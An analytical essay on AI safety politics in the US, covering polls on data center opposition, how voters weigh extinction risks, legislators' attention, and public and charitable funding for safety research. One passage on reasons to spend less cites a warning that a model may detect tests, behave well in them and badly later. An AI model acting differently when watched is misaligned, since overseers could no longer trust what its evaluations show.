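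Two surveys recorded why people objected to data centers. A group of survey researchers describe their August survey in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The New York Times and Siena ran the other in September, asking likely voters whether they "support or oppose the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*.

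| Reason | August survey | Times/Siena |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, including water | 28% | 32% |
| Effects on local life or the community | 15% | 21% |
| Distrust or dislike of AI | 13% | 18% |
| Cost of electricity and other utilities | 10% | — |
| Concerns over AI regulation | — | 10% |
| Local economy and jobs | — | 9% |

A dash means that the published account gives no figure for that reason.

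Electricity bills rank lower as a concern than most accounts of the election suggest. When Reuters asked people directly in June, 77% said they worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. But in the August survey, where people had to think of a reason themselves, only 10% mentioned utility costs. Pew's 44% and Gallup's 1% differ in the same way.

Distrust of AI accounts for a noticeable minority of the reasons, but it is broader than concern about safety. It could mean fear of losing control of a model, dislike of technology billionaires or worry about jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

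Opposition to data centers is nonetheless linked to views on AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers symbolize voters' fear of being replaced by AI as well as rising energy prices. He campaigns for AI safety rules, so he has an interest in this interpretation, but the CBS result gives it some support.

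Party loyalty complicates all of these figures. The August survey found that opposing data centers was associated with voting Democratic even after adjusting for party and ideology, and its researchers suggest that the issue hurt Republicans. Cause could also run the other way, with some voters turning against data centers because President Trump supported them. E&E News describes a Politico poll in which many people said they knew little about data centers, and their opinions shifted noticeably when the question connected the projects with Trump.

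Wilson's scheme helps to explain why this anger produced results. A data center's neighbours live with its noise and its demand for water, they know one another, and they can fill a council meeting. There is no similar local group to campaign for a rule on testing frontier models.

### Who opposes safety rules, and why

People who expect to benefit from AI worry less about how fast it is developing. In the ABC poll, 57% of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats, and Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China. The same pattern appears across countries. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report a survey of 15 countries in which Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's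 effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic.

People who are optimistic about AI may still want rules for it, just as many people who enjoy flying want strict aircraft inspections. Republicans are the more optimistic party, but more of them worry about the speed of AI development than would welcome a faster pace. Outright opponents of safety rules are therefore probably a minority even among Republicans.

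Distrust of government seems to turn people against AI regulation less often than one might expect. In Pew's 2024 survey, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. A similar share feared it would do too little, so many of those who doubted its competence must have wanted it to act anyway. The distrust extends to both parties, with 51% of adults telling Pew in July 2026 that they agreed with neither on AI. That weakens each party's reason to make AI safety its cause, and it may make voters wary of giving the government particular powers. Someone who dislikes the current administration could support outside audits but oppose letting its Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

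A third group doubts the danger. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the ABC poll, only 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). But 73%, including majorities in every party, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Frontier safety bills address that risk too, so someone who dismisses extinction could still support one.

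These reasons come from comparing groups. Pollsters would learn more by asking people who oppose a particular rule to explain why in their own words, as they have done with opponents of data centers.

### How people judge rare, vast harms

Believing in a danger doesn't guarantee that someone will weigh it in proportion to its size. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) tested this for the largest danger of all in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes:

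- no catastrophe happens;
- a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and humanity later recovers;
- a catastrophe kills everyone.

Nearly everyone ranked the outcomes in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised a similar comparison, thought the second difference was much greater, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Only about 23% of participants in the basic version agreed with him.

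The researchers changed the scenario to find out why. When the victims were zebras instead of people, about 44% thought the last step was the worst. When a virus made people infertile without killing anyone, about 47% did. The share rose to about 77% when participants were told that survivors would go on to build a much better world. Reminding participants to think about long-term consequences also raised it. Schubert and colleagues concluded that in the basic version people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and give little thought to the generations who would never live.

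The experiments help to explain why voters don't treat extinction as uniquely bad. They are weaker evidence about views on AI laws, because participants did think extinction should be prevented, and the scenarios didn't involve AI or include the likelihood of the catastrophe. Frontier safety bills also don't depend on the value of future generations; California's threshold for catastrophe, for example, is about 50 deaths.

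Insensitivity to scale could matter more for those bills. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. If people judge AI disasters in the same way, a law that might prevent a million deaths will win little more support than one that might prevent a thousand, though hypothetical payments for birds are only a rough guide to support for AI laws.

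Voters neglect other large and abstract problems too. Rowland's *Poll* describes a survey in which 46% of American voters put inflation among their top three issues and 13% chose the national debt and government spending, although the government spent more on interest than on defence that year. The opinion researcher Karlyn Bowman explained that everyone feels prices, while people "don't think about" the debt in their daily lives. Voters probably neglect AI safety for the same reason, and companies did not need to cause this neglect.

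### What legislators know

Congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much to voters in 2026. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides to choose the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Inflation got 93%, and AI and data centers together got 6%. The aides were right that other issues would come first, but a legislator whose staff ranked AI that low would have had little electoral reason to hold a hearing on it.

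Correcting legislators' mistaken impressions of public opinion can change their votes. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House members. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. If that carries over to AI, some legislators may be underestimating how many of their voters want safety rules.

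ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants binding limits on superintelligence, has briefed legislators on the danger. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes its meetings with members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures, most of whom knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed ControlAI's campaign.

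These results suggest widespread inattention, but parliamentarians who agree to meet a group like ControlAI aren't typical. Such a group might invite 1,000 legislators, of whom 100 already sympathise. If 30% of the sympathisers and 5% of the others accept, it meets 30 sympathisers and 45 others. It could report that 40% of the legislators it briefed support its campaign, even if the briefings changed nobody's mind and only 10% of those invited agree. Signing a statement also takes little effort, and Britain still has no frontier AI law.

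ControlAI could solve the first problem by drawing lots to decide whom to invite this year, then comparing everyone it invited, including those who refused, with everyone it left for later. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports an experiment of this kind. Randomly chosen Brazilian mayors were invited to a session on research showing that reminder letters raise tax payments, and the invitation raised the use of such letters by about 10 percentage points among those who attended. Reminder letters are cheap, raise money and face no industry opposition, so a briefing on AI audits would probably achieve less.

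A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) categorises the witnesses and traces the stories they told about technology. She argues that these stories came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and that participants used them to support certain kinds of regulation while casting others as infeasible or even anti-American.

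If Leach is right, the hearings both informed senators and narrowed their choices. Her method is better at identifying the arguments people made than at showing which ones changed senators' minds. The witnesses also included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who had warned about losing control of AI. In September 2023, the subcommittee's two leaders proposed a licensing system for advanced models. Licensing would have been a strict rule, though Sam Altman had asked for it at the first hearing. Congress never passed the proposal, and its failure can't be blamed on inattention by the senators who wrote it.

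A yearly count of legislators who mention loss of control of AI in speeches and hearings would show how far this concern has spread beyond one subcommittee. Membership of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, about 6% of the House, is a rougher measure.

### After the 2026 incidents

Public attention to AI rose during 2026, but much of the rise came before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Opposition to data centers had been growing for a year by then. According to a monitoring group cited in Fortune (2025), local opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion in data center investment in the second quarter of 2025.

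The incidents had little visible effect on responses to Gallup's open question. The technology category rose from below 0.5% in July to 1% in August, a difference well within the margin of error, and it had also been at 1% in April. The incidents may have done more to change what people fear. By October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking, more than for any other danger in the ABC poll's published results. But without spring results for the same question, nobody can say how much of that concern was new.

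Legislators paid more attention to the election than to opinion polls. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that some Democrats in Congress regard their victories as a mandate to act against technology companies. Representative Greg Casar said the new majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. A Republican lobbyist quoted in the article said the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Alex Jacquez, of a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

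So far, voters and legislators have taken binding action much more in response to anger about data centers than to worry about AI models. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers or related construction, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to The Conversation. On frontier safety, Washington produced only the voluntary accord, and California's auditing laws and the FRONTIER Act both grew out of drafts written before the break-in.

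The new Congress had not met by early December, so it is too soon to call this neglect. Its members could make data centers pay for their own electricity and water, which would satisfy most of the voters who called the subject crucial but would not regulate any AI models.

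## Why safety research receives the funding it does

Congress also decides how much public money goes to safety research, and this funding places no duties on any company. In fiscal 2026 it gave $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. That was the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

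### Who pays, and how much

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. That implies a budget of nearly $60 million for the British institute. It tests models before release, advises officials and funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems act as intended, has more than £27 million from several backers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

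Charities give far more than either government institute. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the charity committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The figures for other charities in the table come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, and many are guesses.

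| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | $10 million | Model testing and standards |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security, building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Grants it makes or recommends to donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | "AI resilience", including effects on young people |
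| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

The bulletin lists 11 charities, whose giving totals roughly $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Some grants appear twice in these totals because one charity passed money to another. The bulletin also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, about $50 million above the charity's own figure.

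Developers' spending on safety research is harder to establish. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Anthropic's draft share prospectus gives no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If the July share was typical, safety research used about $360 million of that, as much as Coefficient Giving committed in the whole of 2025. This estimate is rough because it relies on one week and leaves out salaries.

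The charities' expected total for 2026 is less than 0.2% of the $1 trillion, but the comparison is a little unfair because most of the $1 trillion buys chips and buildings rather than research. Anthropic's 6% is a fairer comparison because both figures behind it cover only research.

### How the definition changes the share

The share of a developer's research budget that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research, including $60 million on looking for dangerous abilities and hidden goals in its models, $100 million on training them to follow instructions reliably, and $200 million on monitoring and computer security. Its safety share is 6% if only the first item counts, 16% with the second and 36% with all three. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least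 a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This developer could claim to have met that target by counting all three items, while a critic who counted only the first could say it had reached less than a fifth of it.

Public budgets are no clearer about what counts as safety research. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, and its plans include "explainable" AI, systems whose decisions people can understand. Some researchers would count that as safety work, but UKRI presents it as a British strength to build on.

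Along with the 6%, Anthropic gave a figure of about 12%, and sources disagree about what it measures. Raj and The Indian Express describe it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing that was AI-driven, which would not measure safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also calls its estimates conservative and says some safety research needs people more than computing.

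### Paying all of the cost for part of the benefit

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for detecting when a model deceives its developer is an example, because every developer can use it and everyone is safer if they do.

A research project is worth doing if its combined benefit to all funders exceeds its cost. But a funder that considers only its own benefit will pay for the project alone only if that benefit exceeds the cost. If a $100 million project would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 20 countries, each country would gain $50 million and none will pay for it alone. If one country would receive a quarter of the benefit, or $250 million, it would gain by paying the full cost even if the other 19 contributed nothing.

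Developers have the same problem, and they also bear only part of the damage from a disaster. A company that publishes a safety method also gives it to its rivals. The theory therefore predicts that companies will pay for safety work that protects their own products and neglect general research. OpenAI's recent spending fits the first part of that prediction. In August 2026 it said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That monitoring mainly protects OpenAI from its own agents.

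Governments exist partly to pay for public goods, which they can do by taxing everyone who benefits. So a large country's failure to fund safety research is harder to explain than a company's, particularly if the benefit to its own citizens alone would justify the cost.

### What Charles Jones calculated

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate how large that benefit might be. He has two disasters in mind, one in which someone uses AI to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, and one in which an AI system does so on its own (Gilson, 2026).

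Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers count as the value of saving one life. If v is that value and δ is the chance that AI kills a given person, removing the risk is worth

δ × v = 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person when the risk is 1%. This is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In an early draft, Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

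The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, which research may be unable to do. If spending x per person lowers the risk to δ(x), a country should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety:

−δ'(x) × v = 1

The answer then depends on the shape of δ(x), which nobody knows. One simple possibility is

δ(x) = 0.01 × [1 − φ(1 − e^(−x/k))]

φ is the largest share of the risk that research could remove. k measures how expensive progress is, and spending k dollars per person removes about 63% of the risk that research can remove. The best amount to spend is k × ln(100,000φ/k) per person, or nothing if that is negative. The table uses invented values of φ and k for 340 million Americans, with the spending spread over 20 years.

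| Share of the risk that research could remove | Expensive progress (k = $10,000) | Cheap progress (k = $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $274 billion a year | $67 billion a year |
| A fifth | $118 billion a year | $51 billion a year |
| A tenth | Nothing | $39 billion a year |

The lowest nonzero figure is more than 20 times what the listed charities expect to give in 2026. But if progress is expensive and research could remove only a tenth of the risk, the best amount to spend is zero. In the top two rows, the best amount is also lower when progress is cheap, because the country gets most of the available safety sooner and can stop spending.

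Jones's model justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tried, even when he placed no value on future generations. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of his results, gives 8.3% of GDP for one case with a lower risk, and 5.9% for one in which spending removes 20% of the risk rather than half. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year if the risk is at the bottom of the range of expert estimates. But that calculation assumes the payment would make AI certain to be safe, which real research doesn't guarantee, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal".

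*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't ask whether it would have any reason to. A reader who accepts this objection should use a lower δ, but δ would have to be far lower to justify current public spending. At $10 million a life, $1 billion of research pays for itself if it cuts the chance that all Americans die by about 3 in 10 million. The United States could therefore gain from funding the research even if no other country contributed, so free-riding doesn't explain why CAISI gets $10 million. The low funding could instead reflect doubt about whether the research works, or officials may never have tried to estimate its value.

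### Budget cuts and a change of name

The Trump administration tried to cut science budgets. For fiscal 2026, it asked Congress for a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic computer science. Congress instead gave the foundation $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, as ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill* reports.

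The budget request is poor evidence of hostility to AI safety, because it would have cut many kinds of science. Congress also rejected proposed cuts to CAISI's parent agency and set aside $55 million for that agency's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. The administration's preference for using AI rather than studying it is clearer in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, July 2026). The government made that pledge while expecting total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

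CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the administration dropped "safety" from the name to signal its priorities, and officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the office kept many of the same functions, and its budget stayed the same.

The administration's actions in 2026 did more to limit the office. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reports that the removal was attributed partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If so, it partly reflected a quarrel with one company rather than opposition to safety research. The publishing ban is stronger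 evidence of opposition because it reduced what the public got for the same $10 million.

In July, however, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The committee had already voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law and, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), authorise $20 million a year for it. A separate spending bill would still have to provide the money. The sponsor of the CAISI bill, Jay Obernolte, thought the office would eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know what the office needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

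Congress provides more money to counter foreign rivals. The 2027 spending bill described in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give $414.2 million to the bureau that enforces export controls. This is more than 40 times CAISI's budget, though the bureau covers far more than AI chips.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. People often shorten this to "20% of its compute", which would have been a much larger promise. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year and it had reserved the full amount throughout, the research would have had 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and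 still given the research a smaller share than the 6% Anthropic reported.

OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Leike's public complaint supports the sources' account, though they may have had grievances. OpenAI may also have continued the research elsewhere in the company.

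Competing priorities explain this better than hostility does, because a company hostile to safety research would have had no need to promise it anything. Anthropic describes the same pressure in its prospectus, which says that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear. The prospectus also says that frequent new releases are necessary to remain competitive. A manager with one cluster of chips and a release due in a month can postpone a safety experiment even if they think it is worthwhile.

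OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost in 2026 does not fulfil its 2023 pledge of 20%. The monitoring covers existing models, while the pledge was for research on controlling much more capable ones.

The company's charitable arm has made promises that are even harder to check. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to causes such as health research but set no time frame, so outsiders can't show that it has broken the commitment. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it later promised $1 billion within a year, for causes that also included jobs and children's mental health. Only part of the money is for AI safety.

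### Too few researchers

Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is now its staff's time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It has responded by making decisions faster and grants larger. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

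This account comes from a post that also advertises jobs, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress the shortage. But Kratsios described the same problem in government, where CAISI has to recruit people who could earn far more from a developer. CAISI and Coefficient Giving both recruit partly from AI developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving hopes that staff at frontier companies will leave to start projects. A new grant may therefore move a researcher from one safety team to another without increasing the total number of safety researchers.

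The shortage helps explain why another $10 billion would not produce ten times as much research next year. It explains less well why the field was so small to begin with, since higher pay and secure grants would have drawn in more people over time. Coefficient Giving also says it turns down good proposals to fund its most important ones, so money and staff time still limit some projects.

### Funders who may never have looked

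Lists of grants show that a few donors provide most of the money. According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the listed charitable funding in 2025. The lists don't show whether foundations that gave nothing rejected AI safety or never considered it.

The three listed funders that gave nothing in 2025 already had close ties to AI, so the rapid growth in 2026 doesn't show that other foundations have become interested in safety research. One is the OpenAI Foundation, another trains people for AI safety work, and the third gets much of its money from existing safety donors. Schmidt Sciences funds some safety research but seems to give it a lower priority, since its AI programme concentrates on beneficial uses and faster progress.

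Campaigners could brief randomly chosen foundations on AI safety, as ControlAI could do with legislators. If those foundations then made many more safety grants than foundations that weren't briefed, it would mean that many of them had been making fewer grants because they hadn't paid attention to the issue.

### Reasons to spend less

Some people think developers already have enough reason to pay for safety, because customers won't buy a model that deletes their files. That is a good argument against public funding for work on ordinary reliability, but a much weaker one against funding work on dangers customers can't see. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model may detect when it is being tested. This would let it behave well in tests and badly later, so customers who had seen only the good behaviour would be satisfied.

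Safety research can also speed up the development of more capable models. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and finds that committing to a fixed safety share in advance becomes riskier when safety work also advances capability. A funder can reduce the problem by choosing projects such as outside tests of dangerous abilities, though developers can also learn from these tests what their models can't yet do.

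Gan's model also has implications for where the computing for safety work should come from. In one scenario, taking computing from customers early on and using it for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. But the model implies that a company that uses most of its computing for research should take the computing for extra safety work from that share, not from its customers. Anthropic is such a company, according to its accounts.

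For charities, the hardest objection is that the money might do more good elsewhere. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, or one in 40,000 of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, safety research would have to cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 40,000 to do better with the same money. That is about 85 times the reduction needed to pass the earlier test at $10 million a life. A donor can therefore accept all of Jones's figures and still give to malaria prevention. Someone who also counts future generations would require a much smaller reduction.

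### Why companies seldom fight the funding

Public funding for safety research has met much less organised opposition than regulation has. The House committee's unanimous vote is one sign of this. In 2024 OpenAI backed a federal bill supporting the AI Safety Institute in the same letter in which it opposed California's SB 1047. It now helps fund Britain's Alignment Project.

Companies have little reason to object to public funding for safety research. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million a year, it would cost about 30 cents per American, and no developer would have to delay a release. Developers also benefit from the work of public institutes. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found in their models. Developers can choose which of CAISI's findings to act on, because nobody is legally obliged to follow them.

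AI companies might start to oppose funding for CAISI if the money came with the power to block a model, which OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have withheld. A developer might also worry that a better-funded institute would find evidence for a stricter law, and it could privately ask an appropriator to limit the funding without leaving a public trace. The lack of a visible campaign against the funding is therefore only moderate evidence that companies are content with it.

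Publicly funded AI safety research has few opponents, but it receives little money because it also has few organised supporters. In Wilson's terms, its costs and benefits are both spread thinly across the public. The researchers who would gain most directly are few, and many already work for developers or charities. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment although the committee's senior Democrat supported it, and FedScoop does not report that any company asked him to.
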